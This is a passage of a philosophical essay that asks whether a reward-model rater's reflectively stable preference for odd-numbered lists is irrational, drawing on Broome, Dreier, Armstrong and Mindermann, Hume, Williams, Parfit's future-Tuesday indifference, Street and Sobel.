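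The agent can also rank gambles by their expected utility. A coin toss between the five-step and three-step answers is worth (2.3 + 1.7)/2 = 2.0, so the agent is indifferent between the toss and the four-step answer. Such preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. As *Money pumping* explains, agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from those axioms. This agent would give up as much as 0.3 units of utility to swap the four-step answer for the five-step one, but it would then give up nothing to swap back.

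The agent's preferences would satisfy the axioms whatever the size of the bonus. This holds even with a bonus of 800, when the agent would choose five steps that wreck the router over four that fix it. AI Impacts makes the more general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that arbitrary desires make a person's desires less unified, but the axioms don't require that kind of unity.

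### Whether consistency rules anything out

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that consistency alone places no limits on a person's choices. He imagines Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home instead of mountaineering.

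That makes some sense, so one could argue that Maurice's preferences don't form a cycle and that the list of outcomes was too crude. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is cowardly, is another. He then has a transitive ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

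But anyone can make the same move. Suppose a rater picks five steps over four, four over three, and three over five. She can insist that five steps instead of four is a different outcome from five steps instead of three, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which removes the cycle. If people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

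Broome considers two ways of preventing this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows the fine descriptions but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both depend on a claim about what it is rational to care about. It might be rational to care about cowardice, for example, but not about the length of the list a rater rejected. Moderate Humeans can't make such a claim, because they hold that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome concludes that they must either allow every pattern of practical preferences or stop being Humeans.

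Developers have to decide which differences between outcomes count before they can call a rater's preferences circular, so consistency isn't a neutral test. A standard reward model already includes one such decision. It scores each answer without taking the paired answer as input, so it can't give "five steps instead of four" a different score from "five steps instead of three".

The utility function above is consistent without any redescription, so Broome's argument doesn't show that liking odd lists is irrational. But the argument does mean that the preference might be irrational despite being consistent. If it isn't rational to care about the number of items, a rater should be indifferent between equally good lists of four and five.

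The best desire-based reply builds on James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996), in which a person's own concerns determine which differences between options count. Maurice imagines being at home with no cowardice involved, as when the alternative was Rome, and compares that with mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because turning down the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly, but he can say which he would prefer. If he would prefer to be at home, the cowardice explains the apparent cycle and his preferences are consistent. If he would still prefer the mountains, or if the comparison never mattered to him, he is irrational. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences, and nobody else has to judge whether cowardice is worth caring about.

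Mamou objects that Dreier's question can miss the source of the cycle. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing, and she chooses home over Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. She might well prefer the mountains to home in Dreier's imaginary comparison, though her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every imaginary pair, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must work through so many comparisons to count as rational.

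Filipović makes the opposite objection, that the test is too permissive. His example is Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault, and these feelings make his preferences circular. Yet he passes Dreier's test if he gives the right answers about imaginary choices.

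A desire-based theorist can still fault Herb if returns are all he wants, because the other shares on offer don't affect how well Fiat serves that aim and so shouldn't affect his choice. But if he also wants, for its own sake, to avoid choosing Fiat over Volkswagen, his choices serve the desires he has. Critics may find that absurd, but desire-based theorists already accept that people can want strange things.

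Filipović would rather describe outcomes coarsely, as things people can trade, and accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. He points out that money pumps work only on outcomes described this way. Even after Maurice redescribes his options, a trader can charge him to swap the mountains for Rome, Rome for home, and home for the mountains again. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, and doesn't think it shows that Maurice is irrational.

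Dreier's reply seems good enough to keep the Humean view from being empty, but it means that no pattern of choices is irrational by itself. Whether a pattern is irrational depends on what the person cares about. Developers then need some way to find that out, and their main evidence is a record of choices.

### Why behaviour can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little a person's choices can reveal about her preferences. They describe her using a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. They generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every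 possible situation, so more observation can't help.

It is easy to see that any reward function fits. Choose whatever R you like, and pair it with a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. The more troubling case is a reversal. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

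(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A perfectly rational person who wants to maximize a reward function R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite of R and always does whatever serves that goal worst. A system that mistook one for the other would work against everything the person wanted.

The odd lists give a small example. If the rater picks the odd list in 69% of equally good pairs, all of these descriptions fit:

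| What she wants | How she chooses | Odd list wins |
|---|---|---|
| Odd lists, by 0.8 | Usually picks what she wants more | 69% |
| Even lists, by 0.8 | Usually picks what she wants less | 69% |
| Nothing at all | Clicks on odd lists out of habit | 69% |
| Good answers, whatever the number of items | A bias tilts close choices towards odd lists | 69% |

The first and last rows are the ones that matter in practice, since one describes a real preference and the other a mistake.

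Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward function. They identify three absurd pairs that are always close to the shortest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner just outputs her behaviour. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both signs, so that she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most.

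The absurd pairs are short because a few lines of code, added to the shortest program for any pair that fits, can compute the person's behaviour and repackage it as a habit or as a reward for acting that way. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of the true pair also takes hardly any code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its opposite. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

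Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description most people would find reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones. It would have to specify the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle disagreements between cultures, and even within one person at different times, about how to judge the same behaviour. They offer this argument as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. A reasonable description of someone's goals and biases may be long, but so is any program that reproduces human behaviour. If people do act by pursuing goals, the shortest such program might contain those goals.

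Even then, the reversed pair would remain, because a program that minimises costs can be as short as one that maximises gains. Special rules against the absurd pairs don't help much. One suggested rule is that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which excludes all three. But using one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion, including equally.

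### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

The Bradley-Terry model makes one such assumption, that raters are noisy maximisers. This excludes a rater who usually picks what she wants less, but it treats every steady bias as something the rater wants. If a quirk of attention draws raters towards odd lists, the model will give those lists a bonus just as if the raters liked them.

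Other assumptions allow for systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a later method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the errors people make. They call it a promising first try, but it still assumes that people are nearly rational. Another approach is to learn the planner from examples where the person's goal is known, then use it to infer goals elsewhere. That works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings.

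Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her action is the same either way, but the algorithm behind it is different. In the first case, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above 50%, while in the second it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. Telling these algorithms apart requires knowing what each part represents, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

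Developers could get useful evidence by asking raters whether they meant to favour odd lists. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Taking raters at their word also means assuming that they want what they say they want.

Developers can reasonably assume that raters choose closer to what they want when they know the facts, have enough time, and are aware of their own pattern of choices. If the preference for odd lists fades under those conditions, developers can attribute it to the planner and call it a mistake. If a rater still chooses five steps over both four and six, developers should treat the preference as something she wants. But they can't get this assumption from the data, because a bias that appears only when people stop and think would produce exactly the same clicks.

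## What desire-based theories say about a preference that is no mistake

Suppose a rater has passed every test so far and still prefers five steps to four. If she asks why she should give up this preference, a desire-based theorist can answer only by pointing to other things she wants, or would want after thinking it over.

### Hume on reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. It can show how ideas are related or what causes what, but such facts matter only to someone who already cares about the outcome. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and he uses arithmetic only to find out how much that is. Hume infers that since reason can't produce a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike), it can't hold one back either. Only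 a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also move a person to act by itself.

Hume also argues that a belief can conflict with reason because it represents the world and may get it wrong, whereas passions don't represent anything. Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so the facts can't contradict it. He concludes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. By the same argument, a liking for lists of five isn't contrary to reason either.

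People often feel that reason requires them to resist a desire. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If the rater feels that reason requires her to stop counting items, she may just be feeling a calm desire to do her job well.

### Present desires and informed ones

Hume's argument is about what reason can condemn, and it leaves open what gives anyone a reason to act. Modern desire-based theorists draw their answer from ordinary cases. *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder, 2007) gives the example of a party tonight where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Their desires explain the difference, and desire-based theorists hold that desires explain all other reasons for action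 too.

Parfit, who rejects desire-based theories, describes two versions of them. On the instrumental version, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it might help fulfil one of her present desires. On the deliberative version, she has a reason to do it if and only if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating in some way. A fact is relevant if knowing it might affect her motivation.

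An example in Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) shows how the instrumental and deliberative versions differ. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, so the instrumental version, taken literally, implies that he has a reason to drink it. The deliberative version doesn't, because he would lose that desire if he knew it was petrol. Williams thinks it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, and he disregards desires that depend on false beliefs.

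His own account starts from everything that can move a person, which he calls her subjective motivational set. The set includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. In later papers he held that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from this set to doing it. Besides finding means to ends, people deliberate by working out how to fit two plans into one day or deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. Sometimes they imagine an outcome vividly and find that they no longer want it.

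Williams admits that no fixed line separates rational thought from inspiration or conversion, and thinks a theory of reasons should preserve this vagueness. Reflective stability is then vague too. If a rater would stop liking odd lists after a month with a charismatic editor who hates them, it may be unclear whether the editor reasoned her out of the preference or converted her.

Williams argues that reasons must connect with a person's existing motivations, using the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams argues that a reason for acting must be able to explain why somebody acts. The family's reason can't explain anything Owen does unless he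 comes to believe in it. A rousing speech might persuade him, but anyone who thinks he had the reason all along must say that he would come to believe in it by deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation has to start from something he already cares about, and if it could lead him from there to the belief, he would have had an ordinary internal reason from the start.

Value-based theorists resist the last step. They can say that someone who deliberates well may simply recognise that a thing is worth wanting, whatever she wanted before. Williams would ask what she has recognised, other than that rational deliberation would lead her to want it. He allows the family to call Owen selfish, or to say that things would be nicer if he enlisted, but he regards the charge that Owen is irrational as "bluff".

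### Why oddness gives her no reason to change

On either version of the theory, any reason the rater has to drop her liking must come from her desires. The liking is reflectively stable, so neither learning more facts nor deliberating will remove it. She can have a reason to drop it only if doing so would serve something else she wants. That reason would come from the liking's effects on her life or from her attitude to having it, not from the fact that the liking is for odd numbers.

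She also has no reason to like odd numbers for their own sake. Parfit stresses that desire-based theories do not allow such reasons. On the instrumental version, however, her liking for odd numbers gives her some reason to keep it, since without it she would choose fewer of the lists she now wants.

She can still have strong indirect reasons to drop her liking for odd numbers, because it may get in the way of something she wants more. Suppose she writes instructions for her father's new phone and adds a fifth step to make the number odd, and the extra step confuses him. She cares more about his being able to call her than about the number of steps, so she has most reason to stop at four. If she can't stop padding her lists while she likes odd numbers, she also has a reason to get rid of the liking. If she can stop, she may keep the liking and not act on it.

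She may also wish she didn't have the preference. Perhaps her grandmother was superstitious about numbers and she would hate to turn out the same way. That gives her a reason to change even if her lists never do any harm. But a desire-based theorist can't assume that her wish to lose the preference should take priority, because she could also end the conflict by no longer minding the resemblance. Which change she has more reason to make depends on what she would care about more after deliberating.

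A desire can be bad for someone even if she never acts on it. Parfit notes that an unfulfilled desire can be distressing or distracting. If every list of four bothers the rater until she recounts it, and she would rather get on with her work, she has a reason to want the liking gone. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, gives the example of wanting to smell petrol. The desire may be irrational because smelling petrol will make you sick, but the smell is not in itself unworthy of desire.

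If none of this applies, the rater's liking can give her a reason to choose a worse answer. According to Parfit, most desire-based theories hold that a reason's strength depends on the strength of the desire. So if she wanted the router instructions for herself, her liking could outweigh the nuisance of the pointless fifth step.

### The objection that reasons become too cheap

Critics think results like this show something wrong with the theory. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, defend Quinn's verdict that this state may explain what he does but gives him no reason to do it.

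Smithies and Weiss make clear that the radio man's behaviour isn't a reflex. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. They argue that you have a reason, in the sense that bears on what it is rational for you to do, only if you could rationally conclude by reflection that you have it. When the radio man reflects, he finds no attraction to the task and no enjoyment or benefit in it, and the mere fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he doesn't even have a desire to turn on radios, because they think desires give us reasons only insofar as they are dispositions to feel attracted to things.

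A desire-based theorist can accept this without changing much, by denying that the radio man has a desire of the relevant kind. A rater who clicks on odd lists out of habit, without finding them any nicer, would then have no reason to do so, and neither would a policy that produces odd lists and feels nothing. A rater who is pleased by a list of five would have a reason to click on it. Hume's calm passions may be a difficulty, since he thought that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. But a calm desire might still dispose someone to feel attraction at times.

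This reply doesn't apply to a case in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), in which a man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepts that counting them is good for him. Rawls is discussing the man's good rather than his reasons, but the same doubt arises about both. The grass counter has the feeling that the radio man lacks, so anyone who still sees no reason for him to count needs a view about which things are worth enjoying.

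Schroeder defends a desire-based theory against a more extreme example. Aunt Margaret wants to re-create a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, and nobody is going to take her there, so building a spacecraft in her back yard would help her get what she wants. A desire-based theory seems to imply that this gives her a reason to start building. But it seems crazy to say that she has any reason to start, and crazier to say that she ought to.

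We can conclude that she ought to only if the weight of a reason depends on how strong the desire is and how well the act promotes it. Schroeder calls this assumption proportionalism and rejects it. On his view, a reason is weighty if a person ought to give it a lot of weight when deliberating, and further reasons determine how much weight she ought to give it. Reasons for belief work in a similar way. If you see Tom leave a library and pull a book from under his shirt, you have a good reason to believe he stole it. If you then learn that he has an identical twin, you should give less weight to what you saw, although having a twin is no evidence that Tom is innocent. Similarly, a strong desire might give someone only a weak reason.

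Schroeder still has to say that Margaret has some reason to build a spacecraft. He admits that this is unintuitive, but argues that it sounds worse than it is. People normally mention a reason only if it deserves attention, and if they don't say what it is, listeners assume it's a good one. So the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, for example, sounds plainly false. It sounds slightly less mad once Schroeder explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and even less so when he adds that this reason is about as poor as reasons get.

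This explains away much of the intuition that Margaret has no reason at all. The account of weight is less secure, because it is only a sketch. A desire-based theorist has to trace the reasons for giving Margaret's wish little weight back to desires, and Margaret may have no desires that would supply those reasons. Other philosophers think Schroeder gave up proportionalism too easily. *In Defence of Proportionalism* (2014) argues that his arguments don't refute the view, though it finds a different problem with it. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that anyone who explains reasons by desires ought to accept proportionalism.

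Under proportionalism, a rater whose liking for odd lists was strong enough would have most reason to follow instructions that wreck her router. A desire-based theorist can accept this. Other people could still call her imprudent or hide the router, but they couldn't say that she had overlooked a reason. That is hard to believe when the preference is this extreme, though it seems like common sense when the preference is a mild liking that harms nobody.

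Even if the critics are right, they have shown only that some desires give their holders no reason to act on them. It doesn't follow that the holders have a reason to lose those desires. Turning on radios may be pointless, but that gives the radio man no obvious reason to seek a cure unless he would rather do something else with his time or the habit does some harm.

### The argument from taste

Sobel argues in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that desires plainly give reasons in matters of taste. Some people have more reason to choose chocolate ice cream and others strawberry, because they react differently to the flavours. Sobel prefers Diet Coke to Diet Pepsi and can't see any reason for this apart from the preference itself, but the preference still gives him a reason to choose the Coke. He also denies that people with unusual tastes have any reason to defer to the majority, even if the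 majority are competent judges.

If Sobel is right, being idiosyncratic isn't a fault in itself. Few people share the rater's liking for lists with an odd number of items, and she can't justify it further, but the same could be true of someone who loves raw onions with jam. Sobel's examples include colours, patterns and simple sounds as well as flavours, so a rater who likes the look or rhythm of five items fits easily. A rater who wants an odd number of items even in documents that nobody will read fits less obviously, because she isn't seeking an experience.

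Parfit objects that desire-based theories are "built on sand", since they derive all reasons from desires that we have no reason to have. But he accepts that when some people like a sensation that others hate, neither group is making a mistake. He calls other attitudes irrational, such as not caring about pain on future Tuesdays. Sobel replies that if we have reasons to follow our tastes, those reasons also come from desires we have no reason to have, so such desires can provide reasons.

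Parfit and T. M. Scanlon hold that you should order chocolate because you will enjoy it more, not because you want it. Sobel asks what enjoyment is. If it is a distinctive feeling, like pins and needles, someone could have it without liking it, and it's hard to see why that person should seek it out. If instead an experience is enjoyable only when the person wants it while having it, desire seems to supply the reason after all.

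Scanlon grants that a pleasant experience involves a desire for it as it occurs. But he replies that this desire alters the experience, and that the reason to seek it comes from the experience as a whole. Sobel then asks whether the person has to like the altered experience too. If so, her reason again depends on her desire. If not, she could have a reason to seek an experience she dislikes.

Tanyi (2011), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, objects that Sobel's comparison with pins and needles is unfair. Tanyi discusses accounts on which pleasure is a felt liking rather than an ordinary sensation, and early neuroscientific evidence suggests that liking and wanting depend on different brain systems. This would let a value-based theorist appeal to enjoyment without appealing to desire. But a felt liking is still a favourable response that differs from person to person, which is much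 of what Sobel set out to defend.

Heathwood accepts that enjoyment involves desire but denies that desires give reasons. The reason to order chocolate comes from having the taste and wanting it at the same time. Heathwood compares this with knowledge. Truth is part of knowledge, but someone can think we have reason to gain knowledge without thinking we have reason to make just anything true. The desire for the taste may be arbitrary, but enjoying it is a good state to be in.

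Heathwood also points out that this desire lies in the future, when you will be eating the ice cream. The main arguments for desire-based theories, including Williams's, tie reasons to what could move a person now. In Parfit's example, a smoker doesn't care about her distant future and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. On a desire-based theory, she has no reason to quit, however much she will mind having lung cancer later. Sobel questions whether these theories should exclude future desires in this way, but theorists who include them give up the link with present motivation that made their view attractive.

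If the rater enjoys lists of five, everyone in this dispute can agree that she has a reason to choose them and that liking them isn't a mistake. They disagree only about what explains her reason. The views differ more if she wants such lists but doesn't enjoy them. A desire-based theorist who doesn't require felt attraction will say that she still has a reason to choose them, but an appeal to pleasure can't supply one.

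On Heathwood's view of well-being, if getting what you want is good for you, then wanting something and getting it can together provide a reason, even without pleasure. But the desire has to last until you get the thing. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, whose six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son has lost interest by then, nobody planning the party needs to take the old wish into account. Similarly, if the rater stopped caring about odd numbers, getting lists of four would be no loss to her.

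## Whether some preferences are irrational in themselves

Desire-based theorists don't consider a preference irrational if its holder is content with it and it doesn't interfere with anything else she wants. Value-based theorists think such a preference can still be irrational, because some things aren't worth wanting. Their best-known example is Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If his indifference is irrational, a preference for odd-numbered lists might be irrational in the same way.

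### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a hedonist who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. But when Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

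Parfit then rules out possible excuses for the man's choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more, and he agrees that he will be the one suffering, just as he would be on any other day. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, with an arbitrary name taken from a false religion. He has no further belief, say about the moral benefits of suffering on Tuesdays, that might help to justify his choice, so his indifference is just a fact about him.

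The man's only defense of choosing the worse operation is that it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason to prefer it, and that anyone who prefers the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. He doesn't accuse the man of inconsistency. At any one moment, the man could rank his options by adding up the pain in each, ignoring any pain on future Tuesdays. That ranking would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as the 0.8 bonus for odd lists does.

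The case is now standard, and Bostrom uses it to discuss the goals of intelligent machines. A critic might say that intuitions about such a bizarre man are worth little, so Parfit compares him with someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Many real people care less about pain the further off it is, and Parfit allows that this common bias is perhaps defensible. He thinks the sudden drop after a year is more open to criticism because the line is arbitrary. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) criticized the common bias more strongly, saying that an ordeal we put off will be just as painful when it comes and just as much ours.

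### Strange desires that Parfit accepts

Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which comes in degrees. He rejects Hume's argument that a desire can't be irrational because it can't be false. He argues that people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives no reason to act on it. He thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting, and more irrational to want something worth avoiding.

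He thinks few actual desires are irrational in themselves. Loving cold showers isn't irrational, and neither is hating the squeak of chalk while not minding very similar squeaks. Even a person who picks the worse of two pains may have a defence, such as wanting to do penance or to toughen up.

Parfit also approves of some whims. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this an excellent whim, though he thinks wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. He doesn't say exactly why the two differ, but he suggests that the object of a crazy-looking desire may have aesthetic appeal.

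A defender of the deliberative theory might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit asks whether this is a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, the theorist has to decide which desires are irrational before he can say what clear thinking is, and so concedes that some desires are irrational in themselves. If it is a prediction, it may be false, and even if it is true, the theory leaves out what is wrong with the indifference. Developers who expect careful reflection to remove their raters' odd preferences are likewise either making a prediction that could be false or building their own view of odd preferences into what they call reflection.

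### Street's defence of the man

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person values and what follows from those values. Her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that Parfit's man is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. She considers two ways of imagining him. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes both and then proposes a third.

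On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. All day on Monday he is content with having scheduled an agonising operation for Tuesday, and once Tuesday begins he regrets it. His Monday self has made his Tuesday self suffer to avoid a smaller pain on another day, and his Tuesday self tries to cancel the operation. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. This makes it harder to judge whether his preferences are irrational, because the Monday self's choice may strike us as cruel rather than irrational.

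On the other reading, he remains indifferent to Tuesday pain even when Tuesday comes. Street's example is an agent called Indy, who has a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history. On Tuesdays, Indy feels pain but is detached from it, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the pain of hot coals. He stays calm and doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so scheduling the operation for a Tuesday looks sensible.

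Street also considers a much nastier character, Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula. Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and neither the facts nor any of his other values count against this aim. Street accepts that he is making no mistake about his own reasons. The rest of us have good reason to stop him, but that reason comes from our values. She concludes that what matters is contingent on what a valuer happens to start out valuing. She adds that such characters would be very unlike any human being we know.

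Many people will find this hard to accept. Chappell (2010), in *Subjective Prohibitions*, imagines Bob, who is firmly determined to torture a puppy. Torturing it would make him feel sick and loathe himself, but on reflection he endorses torture as his highest goal, above even his own future happiness. Desire-based theories seem to imply that Bob ought to do it, and that not doing it would be contrary to reason. Chappell thinks this is absurd, and that we can reject it without first showing that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. Even a nihilist, who thinks there are no reasons at all, can agree that Bob has no decisive reason to torture the puppy.

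Schroeder could try to avoid this result, since he denies that a stronger desire always gives a weightier reason. Street would find this harder, because she openly accepts the result in Caligula's case. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that her theory also relies on assumptions about what matters that it was supposed to avoid, and that it is really a kind of relativism.

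### A man who has to know what day it is

Chappell thinks Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that pain no longer bothered him and infer that it was Tuesday. Pain affects him differently on that day, so his preference may be tracking the difference in the experience rather than the date.

Chappell's own reading is of a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. What he believes about the date now affects him. If he wrongly thinks that it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday feels as agonising as it would on any other day. Chappell offers this man a choice:

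- We wait until Tuesday, then use a machine to give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday.
- We wait until Wednesday, then use the machine to give him moderate suffering.

Chappell asks Street whether Indy, who is supposed to be indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, would choose intense suffering on a Tuesday or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Indy has been brainwashed so that he can't detach himself from the pain. Anyone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will, by definition, choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and this never came up before because he never suffered on them. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

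This argument succeeds against Indy. He seemed sane because his Tuesday pains weren't so bad for him, and the machine removes that explanation. But it doesn't refute Street's general view. She could say that someone who coherently chooses the intense suffering is strange and unlucky but not mistaken, and she has already said as much about Caligula. Chappell then relies on the intuition that the choice is irrational. That intuition is better evidence than one about Indy would be, because Chappell has ruled out the innocent explanations, but he gives no further argument to anyone who doesn't share it.

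Parfit's own description also conflicts with both readings. He says that throughout every Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. That isn't true of Indy, and it is true of Chappell's man only when he is wrong about the date. The description best fits a man whose preferences flip at midnight. He might pay $20 on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay another $20 on Tuesday morning to move it back.

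The obvious problem with his choice on Monday is that he will hate the result on Tuesday. But that hatred is also an attitude, much like a desire, so a desire-based theory might explain his mistake if it counted a person's later attitudes.

### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses a similar case to argue directly against desire-based theories. This time the person doesn't care about some future period of agony, whatever day it falls on. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, quotes the main passages from a draft of the book, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

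1. Someone knows that a future event would cause her agony. Even after ideal deliberation, she has no present desire to avoid it, and avoiding it would serve none of her other present aims.
2. On desire-based theories, all of a person's reasons depend on her present desires and aims, or on those she would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. So on these theories she has no reason to want to avoid the agony, or to try to.
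4. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit says that the person in the first premise may not care now about her future agony, but he agrees that she will want it to stop when it comes. This answers the possible objection that she couldn't exist because an experience isn't agony unless she badly wants it to stop.

Sobel points out that agony is a better test of desire-based theories than morality. Many desire-based theorists accept that people have reason to be moral only if they care about being moral. They would find it harder to say the same about avoiding future agony.

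Street nevertheless rejects the fourth premise. According to Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2019), Street thinks most people have present desires that give them a reason to avoid future agony, such as a general wish for future pleasure or compassion for their later selves. In her view, they generalise too quickly from their own case and conclude that everyone must have such a reason. She thinks they would lose that conviction if they managed to imagine a consistent person who truly didn't care about future agony.

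That explains how the conviction could be mistaken, but doesn't show that it is. People who still hold the conviction after imagining such a person as vividly as they can will want a better answer. Sobel, who is one of them, accepts the fourth premise and argues against the second.

### Whether disliking is a kind of desire

Parfit's view of pain leaves him more exposed to this attack than one might expect. He thinks that the state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that the sensation itself is not. In his view, people like some sensations and dislike others without having any reason to, but once someone dislikes a sensation, she has a reason to avoid it. This is close to what a desire-based theorist would say, unless likes and dislikes are something other than desires.

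Parfit gives several reasons for distinguishing our likes and dislikes of sensations from desires. He compares them with what he calls meta-hedonic desires, which are about whether we are having sensations we like or dislike. A person's desire not to be in pain is fulfilled if she loses the sensation or stops minding it, but nothing counts as fulfilling a dislike. She can want to avoid a pain next week, but she can't dislike it until she feels it. She can have reasons for wanting to avoid pain, but none for disliking the sensation. Parfit also thinks that likes can create reasons, whereas desires can't.

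Sobel replies that this last difference assumes what Parfit needs to prove. The other differences show at most that likings differ from meta-hedonic desires, and likings could still be desires of another kind. For instance, you also can't satisfy a desire to smell a flower by losing that desire.

Sobel also asks what it could mean to like one sensation more than another. The natural test is to let someone experience both and see which she prefers for how it feels, which is a test of preference. The philosopher Roger Crisp offers a counterexample in which someone who has never felt serious pain briefly wants it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of how it feels.

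If likings are desires, they have the best claim of any desires to provide reasons, since people are rarely as well informed about anything as they are about the experience they are having. But Sobel doesn't think it matters much whether likings are classified as desires. The old dispute was about whether things are worth choosing because we favour them or independently of our attitudes. Liking is a way of favouring something, so a reason that comes from disliking agony belongs on the desire-based side.

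This seems right, but it doesn't yet help the person in Parfit's argument, because she has to decide now and won't feel the dislike until later.

### From later reasons to present ones

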